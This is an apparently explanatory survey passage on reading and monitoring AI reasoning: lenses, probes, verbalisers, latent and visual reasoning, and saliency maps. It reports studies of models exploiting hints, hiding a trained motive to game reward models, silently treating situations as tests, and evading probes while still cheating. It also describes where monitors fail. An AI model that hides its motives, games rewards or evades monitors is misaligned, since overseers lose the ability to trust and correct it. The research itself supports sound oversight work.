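The simplest tool is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens. At the end of a forward pass, a model scores every token by multiplying the last hidden state by a list of numbers for that token. A researcher can do the same multiplication with any other hidden state and see which tokens score highest. This is like testing the road map's vectors for F, except that it tests for the whole vocabulary at once.

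The logit lens works well near the top of a model. Lower down, the model may store the same concept in a different direction, and the list of tokens is often meaningless. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. The researchers calculated how small changes to the hidden states in one layer would alter the final hidden states, both at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

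token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm rescales it, W holds the output vector of every token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Without J, the formula is the logit lens. When a Claude model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In its basic form, the J-lens can only detect concepts that fit into a single token.

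A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from cases where the answer is known and trains a formula such as

probability = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the numbers w and b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On road maps, a probe could learn to detect whether F is within reach. Probes take little compute to train and can find things that no single word describes, but the researcher has to know what to look for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the hidden state, and the model may not be using it.

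A more ambitious method is the activation verbaliser, a language model that receives a hidden state in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and then writes about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier versions. LatentQA trained a model to answer questions about hidden states taken from conversations that followed a known instruction. Activation Oracles (December 2025) found that such a model answers better if it first practises reconstructing text from hidden states. A user can ask it something like "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" But this kind of training needs hidden states whose contents researchers already know, so it covers only a narrow range of cases.

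### What the vectors of small latent reasoners contain

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI, two methods that replace written reasoning steps with vectors. They trained GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model on school arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles, using six vectors per question. Before trying to read the vectors, they ended the latent reasoning early and made the models answer, to check whether the answers depended on the vectors.

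On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any vectors, whereas models that wrote out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps, or after vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On both sets of puzzles, Coconut's vectors gave these models no advantage over answering immediately, and CODI's accuracy with vectors was within 0.4 percentage points of its accuracy when answering immediately.

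This counts against the claim that Coconut solves such puzzles by following many routes at once in its vectors. Hao and colleagues had already found that pause tokens did nearly as well. The model might still search in some way while it reads the question, but it would not have needed a search decoded from the vectors to reach its answer.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the models did need at least some of their vectors. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the model has to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take. In Coconut's vectors, the logit lens showed 3 and 10 among the most likely tokens, then 30, then 5 and 8, then 40, and finally the correct answer, 70. To look for such patterns across many problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that checked whether the numbers in a known solution appeared in a suitable order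 among the ten most likely tokens.

When Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found a valid solution 65% of the time, or 93% if it could also take numbers from the question. For the other three models, it found one 65% to 71% of the time with the question's numbers but only 8% to 17% without them, because their vectors mostly held results such as 30 and 40. As a control, the program searched for five solutions to unrelated problems and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

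A monitor does not have the right solution to compare with, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to decode the steps without it. In this second method, they guessed which calculation produced each number and tested the guess by changing the question. If the 30 decoded from a vector comes from 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each, changing 3 to 4 should turn it into 40. With three tests for each step, the method recovered a full set of steps for 67% of Coconut's correct answers with GPT-2 when every test had to succeed, and for 93% when one success was enough.

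It did much worse on wrong answers, which a monitor most needs explained, by up to 62 percentage points. With the Llama model, Coconut's rate of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the readable results may be an artefact of training on written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning with less exposure to written steps might store its results in a form the logit lens cannot read.

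Translating one vector at a time can also misrepresent how the steps depend on each other. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, setting one of the six vectors to zero changed 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers in several of the models, and some vectors mattered far more than others. Changing one step mostly affected the next in models that wrote out their reasoning, but in Coconut and CODI it often directly affected a much later step. Reading those models' vectors in order as a chain of deductions would therefore be misleading.

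The researchers then looked at yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. When they scored both answers directly after each vector, the model seemed to settle on one early. But when they put each vector into a separate prompt and read the next-token probabilities, both answers still had substantial probability until the last vector. Two reasonable ways of reading the same states therefore gave different results for when the model settled on an answer.

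### When training makes the vectors matter less

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) used ProsQA logic puzzles to test whether a model's answer follows the route it is supposed to depend on. On the road map, this would be like asking whether A leads to F or to an unconnected town G, then replacing the road from E to F with one from E to G. A model that follows the roads should change its answer from F to G.

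They built 405 such pairs of puzzles and checked every answer with an ordinary search program. Among the puzzles that each GPT-2 model had first answered correctly, these are the shares in which it also switched to the new correct answer:

| How the model reasons | Answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Written steps | 72.5% |
| Coconut | 16.6% |
| CODI | 3.8% |
| Immediate answer | 0.3% |

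Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original puzzles. As its training moved through the stages with two and three vectors, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of answers that followed the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When Jin and colleagues delayed the switch from two vectors to three, this fall also came later, so the loss of the written steps seems to have caused the fall. As training went on, replacing all the vectors with random noise also changed fewer and fewer answers.

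Coconut could handle edited puzzles as long as its original answer was still right. On a matched set late in training, it scored 96.8% after edits that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% after edits that changed it, so the edits did not simply confuse the model.

The pattern did not hold for every task. As training went on, replacing the vectors with noise changed more answers on open-ended arithmetic but fewer on a two-option version of the same problems. This fits what Dilgren and Wiegreffe found, since a model can more easily use a shortcut to choose between two names than to get a number it has to calculate.

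Jin and colleagues also tried to make the vectors more readable by training each one to predict the first token of the place that the missing written step would have reached. At the end of training, 30% of answers followed the edit, compared with 10% under the standard method, and accuracy was also higher. The 30% rate is still far below the rate for written steps, and they tested the method on only one small model and one task.

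### Monitoring written and hidden reasoning side by side

In August 2026, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov directly compared written and non-verbal reasoning in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They used versions of Llama-3.2-1B that answered immediately, wrote out their steps, or reasoned in vectors using CODI or SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT is a variant of CODI with a decoder that learns to write out the step each vector replaces. The questions came with a hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020", and a monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the answer. Some of the models ignored hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all the models to exploit them.

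The score, AUROC, is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen answer that relied on the hint higher than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows results on kinds of questions that the monitors had not seen in training. The text monitor read the written steps when the model produced them, the logit lens's words for CODI and SIM-CoT, and only the final output for the model that answered immediately.

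| How the model reasons | Arithmetic: text monitor | Arithmetic: probe | Everyday questions: text monitor | Everyday questions: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Immediate answer | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The type of question made more difference than the form of reasoning. In written arithmetic, a hint often left a visible contradiction. The model calculated one number and then gave another in 79% of the answers that relied on a hint and 4% of the others. On everyday questions, the model could write plausible reasons for whatever the hint suggested. SIM-CoT's decoder did not help much, and on everyday questions it kept producing fragments that began with "People", whichever vector it decoded.

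Ferreira and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor. However, their hints always gave the correct answer, so an answer counted as relying on the hint only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong. If a model follows nearly every hint, a monitor could score well just by recognising which questions are too hard for the model. That might explain why the monitors did so well on the model that answered immediately, without any reasoning to monitor. Wrong hints would avoid this problem, but Ferreira and colleagues did not use them because a monitor could then detect most reliance on hints by checking whether the answer matched the hint.

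### Training a translator by reversing the translation

All these studies used models with at most four billion parameters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic studied much larger models that reason in ordinary text, and translated each hidden state into a few short paragraphs instead of single words. They built a "natural language autoencoder" from two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes the paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the hidden state from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that lets the reconstructor get close to the original state, so nobody has to know in advance what the state contains.

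They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean state)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The two copies first learned from summaries written by another Claude model and reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

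The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers then looked for and found training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer.

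Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs in the descriptions that Claude often represents a situation as a test without writing that it is one. These signs appeared in 16% of runs of a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding and on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

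### Where a fluent translation may come from

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can write a plausible description from very little information. Suppose an AI reads in a conversation that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. Any capable model given these facts might infer that the situation is a test. If the verbaliser picks up only the topic from the AI's hidden state and adds this inference itself, its description will seem to reveal the AI's reasoning when it actually reflects the verbaliser's own.

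A description can also be accurate and still add nothing beyond what is in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their verbaliser on facts the model could infer from the text, such as a user's occupation. They acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tests. The tests can therefore show that training improves the verbaliser, but not that the verbaliser reveals anything a monitor couldn't get by reading the conversation.

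Asking the verbaliser a question makes guessing easier, because the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested question-answering verbalisers, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test with a query about bypassing electronic locks, one verbaliser invented an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. The autoencoder gets no question and sees only one hidden state, so it has fewer clues to guess from. The researchers still think it could in principle infer more than the state contains.

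The translation method does make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. But these checks only cover claims about the text, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

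### Ways to verify a translation

Reconstruction is a partial check on the verbaliser's text. The reconstructor could not recover much of the hidden state from general guesses, but it might succeed without any explanation of what the model was doing. The verbaliser could copy out the original passage, and the reconstructor, being a copy of the same model, could read it and arrive at much the same state. The verbaliser does sometimes quote the passage, though its output is too short to reproduce most training passages.

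The two copies could also develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstruction got only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. As reconstruction improved, the share of false claims stayed about the same.

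Another check is to train a model to have a hidden motive and see whether the tool helps uncover it. The researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study that the models used to grade AI answers have 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these preferences and hide this. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

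This is a clear improvement, although the auditor still failed in most attempts. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its parameters already contained the invented study. When given a hidden state about chocolate, it may have produced the study from those parameters instead of reading it from the hidden state. This hardly matters for an auditor, because the verbaliser reveals the secret either way. A verbaliser copied from a model without the secret would give stronger evidence that the descriptions report what a hidden state contains.

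Researchers can test a description more directly by changing the hidden state and checking whether the model behaves as the description implies. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to refer to a mouse, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into hidden states. They then added the difference between the two to the model's actual state. About half the time, the model finished the couplet with a mouse-related rhyme.

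Adding "mouse" to a description might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and applied the difference between the original and edited versions at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The edit named no particular number, so it must have worked through the model's handling of the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

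Parts of a description can be wrong even when the intervention succeeds. The description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also quoted a line about "my white jacket" that was not in the text.

The J-lens allows more precise edits because each of its directions belongs to one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers themselves. Both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of "8".

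The J-lens experiments also show that a word can appear in the lens without affecting what the model does next, which could mislead a monitor. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens during every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

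The J-lens also missed information that a model was evidently using in another form. A model continuing a text with lines of about 46 characters broke its own lines at roughly the right place, yet no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The part of a hidden state that the J-lens can express never accounted for more than about 10% of the state's variance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the thoughts a person can describe and reason with, as opposed to the brain activity that keeps the body upright. Relying on the lens for monitoring therefore means assuming that a harmful plan would appear in the part it can express.

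Verbalisers can miss things too. In the scenario with the engineer, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside that remark did not mention this suspicion. A lack of suspicious descriptions is therefore weak evidence that a model is behaving normally.

Checking every hidden state would also take a lot of computation. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each one, so describing a chain of 1,000 latent steps would take about 500,000 tokens, far more than most written chains of thought contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes need much less computation, but Ferreira and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models learned to evade them. A developer who trained a model to satisfy a probe could get the result Baker and colleagues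 got with written notes, where the model kept cheating after the warning signs disappeared.

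## Models that reason with pictures

Drawings can show shapes and positions that are awkward to describe in words, and people can look at them, whereas they can't read a model's internal vectors. However, some methods called "visual" never produce a drawing, and when a model does draw, its answer may not depend on the drawing.

### Four ways to work visually

The simplest method is to edit the image that came with the question. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can crop and zoom in on images while it reasons, and an earlier system, Visual Sketchpad, uses drawing tools. For a geometry problem, the model might write that it needs a line from a corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, have a program draw it, and look at the new figure before writing its next step. The 2025 survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* explains that such a line can turn a difficult deduction into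 a pattern the model can recognise.

Other models generate a new picture at each step. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) introduced Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, in which the model chooses each move in words and then draws the result. *Visual Planning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used no words at all, and its model was trained only on images and video. Given a picture of a maze, the model draws the traveller one square further on, then keeps drawing one move at a time until the traveller reaches the exit.

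A video model can show the whole solution in one clip. Researchers have studied this most closely in diffusion models, which start with random noise in every frame and remove it over many steps until a clear video remains.

The fourth method, used by Mirage and LVR (Latent Visual Reasoning), keeps the "picture" in hidden states. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) studied LVR and three similar models in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* Such a model writes a start marker, feeds its hidden states back in as Coconut does, often for 6 to 12 steps, and then returns to words. In training, a vision encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into vectors) processes a helpful picture, such as a close-up of the relevant object, and the model learns to produce similar vectors. The model doesn't draw a picture when it answers a new question, so there is no image for a person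 to inspect.

### Where pictures beat words

Xu and colleagues compared reasoning in pictures with reasoning in words on three grid puzzles: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, getting through a maze, and carrying a printer to a table. The results table shows how often each model found a valid route of the shortest possible length.

| Puzzle | Words, after imitating solutions | Pictures, after imitating solutions | Pictures, after reinforcement learning |
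|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 68.6% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Maze | 60.9% | 59.0% | 74.5% |
| Printer | 31.3% | 33.8% | 75.8% |
| Average | 53.6% | 56.1% | 80.6% |

After training by imitation alone, the text and picture models scored nearly the same. Reinforcement learning then improved the picture model a great deal, but it lowered the text model's score on the frozen lake task to 60.1% at best. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the text model misreading the grid. When text models first wrote down the grid as coordinates, about a quarter of their descriptions were wrong. The two models had also learned from different material before the experiment, so the form of reasoning was not the only difference between them.

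If verbal reasoning lags behind reasoning with pictures mainly because models misread images, it should catch up as they get better at reading them. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) provides some evidence of this. Without special training, Gemini 3 Flash solved 73.9% of the paper's mazes and 99.3% of its Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. But GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the same mazes, so the improvement is far from general.

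The same paper has the best evidence in favour of pictures, because it compares the forms within a single model. Wu and colleagues took BAGEL, an open model that can both write and draw, and trained copies of it on worked solutions that tracked the changing scene in pictures, in words or symbols, or not at all. Pictures won clearly when the model had to:

- predict where the holes will be after someone folds a sheet of paper, punches it and unfolds it
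- follow a ball as it bounces around a box
- keep track of objects as someone adds, removes and recolours them
- work out how a stack of cubes looks from an unseen side.

On paper folding, the picture version matched the version that used words with less than a quarter as many training examples. On the cube task, more than half of the intermediate views it drew had the right shape, while the accuracy of views written as grids of symbols fell to nearly zero. Reinforcement learning improved both versions on the three tasks where Wu and colleagues tried it, but did not close the gap.

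On mazes and Sokoban, pictures gave no clear advantage. Wu and colleagues explain this with a theorem about how much it helps to track the scene:

reduction in uncertainty about the next step ≤ min(what the tracking reveals about the scene, what the next step needs to know about the scene)

Only the traveller's position changes in a maze, so most of what a picture shows stays the same. On a five-by-five grid, the position takes fewer than five bits to state. It did not have to be written down, because when a copy of BAGEL was trained on solutions that left out the coordinates, a probe could still read the position almost perfectly from its hidden states. This agrees with the table above, where pictures had no advantage on mazes until reinforcement learning.

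In a July 2026 test, current models did much better at geometry when they reasoned in words than when they also used drawings. In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 questions about images and removed those that a model could usually answer from a written caption. In one condition, the models reasoned in words with the original image in view. In the other, they also had a drawing program mark up the image and then viewed the result. With drawing, GPT-5.5's score was 46% rather than 81% on geometry problems and 41% rather than 69% on spatial puzzles. Drawing helped some models on other tasks, for instance raising o3's score on everyday physics from 63% to 75%.

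The drawing program may be a large part of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge gave the models' choices of what to draw an average of 0.96 to 0.99, but rated the accuracy of the drawings only about 0.6. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest (58.2%) when it planned drawings that were never made, against 57.0% with words alone and 56.2% with the drawings. For that model, deciding what to mark seems to have been at least as useful as seeing the marks.

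Video models have improved but still trail systems built for a particular task. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (November 2026) gave Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 a few solved examples with each problem. When asked to show a person walking through a nine-by-nine hedge maze, Omni made significantly fewer errors with five examples than with none. On a set of 50 reasoning tasks, the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and on some tasks extra examples made the results worse because the models blended the examples' layouts. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) found that the video models they tested failed abruptly once a maze needed 12 steps, and could solve longer ones only by joining several clips.

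### Whether the answer depends on the picture

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a picture as they do with written steps, by changing or removing it.

Yan and colleagues replaced the marked-up images with natural-looking but wrong ones. In three-dimensional scenes, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. On questions that required combining several facts about a scene, o3's accuracy fell from 59% to 35%. Across all the questions, the wrong images changed 33% to 54% of answers, depending on the model, though some answers would probably change on a second attempt anyway. So the models use what they see, even where correct drawings barely help them, and a faulty drawing can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without one.

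Geometry was again the exception. GPT-5.5 scored 55% with the deliberately wrong drawings and 46% with the supposedly correct ones. With only 100 geometry problems, the difference could be partly chance, but it fits the low scores for drawing accuracy.

Models that keep their pictures in hidden states fared worse in such tests. Viveiros and colleagues replaced the visual states of four models with zeros, random noise or the vectors for part of an unrelated image, or skipped them. For every model on both main sets of questions, at least one of these changes left accuracy within two points of normal. Supplying ideal states computed from a helpful picture also made little difference. One version of the LanteRn model scored 83% with either its own states or ideal ones, and 82% with noise.

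This is partly because the training pictures were mostly close-ups of the input image, so the states added nothing the model could not already see. When Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on images with the relevant region blacked out, it scored 75% with states that showed the missing region and 59% with noise. They also tried puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, with states that showed the rotation. Here the model learned to use helpful states but not to produce them. It scored 86% with ideal states but only 33% with its own, where guessing would give 25%.

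Much of the benefit of these methods seems to come from the format and from how the model directs its attention to the original image. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports that in several settings a model kept 78% to 100% of the score improvement when it had only the markers that open and close the visual passage, with nothing between them. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) also concludes from interventions that the hidden states hardly help.

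### Written reasoning turned into an image

A picture can also contain text. A vision encoder can turn a page of small print into fewer vectors than the text has tokens, so a model might save computation by reading its reasoning from an image. The VTC-R1 method converts a model's earlier reasoning to images and feeds them back to the model.

In *Optical Reasoning*, Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) typeset whole solutions as images and gave them to five models. In 7 of 20 comparisons on mathematics and science questions, the images led to at least as many correct answers as the text, with about 29% fewer tokens. In the other 13, the best image setting scored 2.7 points lower on average. Compressing the print further could remove most of the benefit of having the solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 99% of school arithmetic problems right after reading the solutions as text, 76% from images that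 used a fifth as many tokens, and 74% with no solution. Most of the experiments used ready-made solutions with the final answers removed, so they show how well models read such images more than how well they reason with them.

A person who opens one of these images loses very little, because it still contains the sentences. A monitor that accepts only text would first have to convert the image back to text, which could introduce mistakes. Bian and colleagues also had an image generator redraw solutions as panels of diagrams and formulas. These panels may be easier to understand, but someone would have to check that the generator had not changed a step.

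*Render-of-Thought* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses images, but gives a person no reasoning to read. During training, it renders each written solution as a one-line image and teaches the model to produce hidden states that match an image encoder's vectors for that image. A second stage drops the matching requirement and trains only for the right answer. In use, the model produces 32 hidden states and then its answer, without making an image. A four-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% on four sets of arithmetic problems with this method, against 79.3% with written steps, which took about 108 tokens.

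Wang, Li and colleagues say that the method makes hidden reasoning "explicit and traceable". In October 2026, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested that claim. They set two conditions for visual hidden states to count as reasoning:

1. The answer must rely on the states. If someone removes them and leaves the question in place, the model's answers should change.
2. The states must carry the reasoning. A decoder that sees only the states, and not the question, should recover a valid solution to that particular problem.

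They applied the test to Render-of-Thought, to DLR (a related method that chooses its states from a fixed set of codes), and to their own method, CALR. The first four rows give accuracy on 300 arithmetic problems, and the last row comes from a separate experiment.

| What the answering part of the model receives | Render-of-Thought | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and its own states | 43.0% | 53.0% | 64.3% |
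| Question and another problem's states | 42.0% | 53.0% | 1.4% |
| Question without states | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Its own states without the question | 2.0% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| *Arithmetic steps recovered by the decoder* | 1% | 53% | 74% |

Render-of-Thought meets the first condition because it cannot answer without its states. It fails the second because another problem's states work almost as well, which means the states contain almost no information about the problem being solved. A test that only deleted the states would not have revealed this. DLR has the opposite fault, since its states contain about half of the working but the model does not use them when it answers.

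CALR avoids both faults through its training, in which a separate reader has to give the answer from the states without seeing the question, and a text-recognition model has to recover the written solution from the same states. As a check, Wei, Jiang and colleagues compared the recovered text with the solutions to other problems, and only 7% of the steps matched.

A further experiment makes it unlikely that CALR's states simply contain the final answer beside some readable working, a possibility the results above leave open. The researchers replaced the second of four blocks of states in one problem with the matching block from another problem, then let the model generate the last two blocks again. For example, the first problem might require 3 × 4 = 12 and then 12 + 5 = 17, and the other 4 × 5 = 20 and then 20 − 3 = 17. If the model carries the borrowed 20 forward, it should answer 20 +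 5 = 25, which is the answer to neither problem. It gave the predicted answer in 75% and 80% of cases in two sets of 120 problems, but in fewer than 1% when they swapped the block only at the moment of answering.

This is much stronger evidence than the other hidden-state methods have produced, but the second condition requires a valid solution, and the decoder still missed about a quarter of the steps on average. CALR was also much less accurate than written steps, scoring 63.8% against 81.2% on the main arithmetic set and 16.8% against 53.4% on a version with larger numbers. And because Wei, Jiang and colleagues trained the states to suit this decoder, a readable result shows less about what else the states might hold.

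### What an overseer could check

On the road map used earlier, a model might answer by drawing a line from A through C and E to F. A person can see at once whether the line follows the roads. A program can check it too, if it can identify which roads the line covers.

Xu and colleagues wrote such a program for their grid puzzles. It compares each picture with the one before, works out which move the traveller made, and rejects impossible moves such as walking through a wall. They used it to score moves in training: 1 point for a move towards the goal, 0 for a legal but useless move, and −5 for an impossible one. A monitor could use the same program. Between 61% and 78% of the failed routes from the model that had only imitated solutions contained an impossible move. But the program relies on a grid allowing only a few moves, and nobody could list all the legal changes to a photograph of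 a busy street.

Asking another AI to judge the pictures is more flexible but less reliable. *Wan-R1* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model gave a perfect score to a maze video with obvious glitches and described it as glitch-free. A judge can also miss errors if it sees only the final frame. A traveller shown at the exit may have passed through a wall on the way, so *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) instructs the judge to evaluate the frames in between.

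Even a perfect check of the route would not show why the model left out the other roads. The line through C and E looks the same whether the model found that D is a dead end, never considered B, or guessed. The model could state in words that no road leaves D, but showing this in a drawing would require agreed rules like those for Shin's diagrams.

Videos have a further problem, because the order of the frames is not the order of the reasoning. Newman and colleagues found that the plan for the whole maze is in place early in the process of removing noise, long before the picture is clear. A viewer who sees the traveller turn at a junction will naturally but wrongly assume that the model made its choice there. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, tested the order of the reasoning by adding noise. When they scrambled every frame at a single step of the process,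 the model's score fell from 0.685 to below 0.3. When they scrambled a single frame at every step, it fell much less, because the model could repair that frame from its neighbours.

The rejected options are visible in the early steps. At each step, the researchers subtracted the noise that the model predicted was left, which gave a blurry draft of the finished video. Early drafts of a maze showed several routes at once, and the wrong ones faded in later drafts. Wang, Cai and colleagues found overlapping options like these in 72% of the 200 examples they inspected by eye. On the road map, an early draft might show faint lines to both D and E, while the finished video would show only the road to E. A developer who saved the drafts could see that D had been an option, but not why the model rejected it.

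## Explaining an AI's decision to people with pictures or with words

Developers also make pictures for people who have to decide whether to accept a model's answer. A hospital program that finds pneumonia on a chest X-ray might colour the part of the lung that influenced it, write a sentence about what it found there, or both. A doctor needs the explanation to help tell the program's mistakes from its correct answers, while an engineer studying how the program works needs it to reflect what the program computed. Some popular kinds of picture turned out to reveal little about the model, and text that people enjoy reading has often made them worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

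### How the pictures are made

A saliency map is an overlay that marks the regions of an image said to have influenced a decision. Many of these maps use a gradient, which measures how much the model's score for an answer would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the list of pixel values and S is the score.

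Suppose an image has only two pixels and the score is S = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second, so the first stands out on the map. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. If the first pixel is nearly black (0.1) and the second is bright (0.9), the results are 0.3 and 0.45, so the second stands out instead. Both maps are right, because the gradient shows which pixel would change the score more if altered, while the product shows which pixel contributes more to the current score. A viewer who sees only the coloured overlay can't tell which one it shows.

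Other methods change the calculation to make the map clearer. Guided backpropagation works back through the network one layer at a time, replacing negative values with zero. Grad-CAM, which is popular in medical imaging, calculates the gradient for the network's last image-processing layer instead of the pixels. That layer divides the image into a coarse grid, so the map shows soft patches rather than fine lines.

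A feature visualisation explains one part of a network rather than one decision. The part is usually a unit, which is a single artificial neuron or a group of them that applies the same filter across the whole image. To make one, a program starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes it so that the unit responds more strongly. If the unit responds to feathers, the noise turns into something feathery.

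In a graph of internal features, each feature is a box, and arrows show which features strengthen or weaken others. For the earlier question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the graph might lead from "spins webs" to "spider" to "8". A person or another model chose these labels after looking at what activates each feature, so the graph is partly a verbal explanation. Someone who doubts an arrow can change the feature at its start and see what happens, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". But a graph of every connection in a large model would be unreadable, so researchers leave most of them out, and some of the missing ones may matter.

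### Saliency maps that hardly depend on the model

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that explains a trained network should change when someone randomises the network's parameters. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by randomising an image classifier's layers from the top down and recomputing the maps for a photo of a junco, a small bird. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, did not, even when every layer was random.

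In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network could memorise the false labels, but on new images it did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it had for a network trained on the correct labels. They point out that if maps of medical scans stayed the same after the diagnoses were assigned at random, the maps could not be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

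The maps that failed look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A crisp outline of a bird is convincing because a person would have looked at the bird too. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values causes a similar illusion, since it copies some of the image into the map. The bird was still visible in these maps after several of the model's layers were randomized, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer no longer resembled the original.

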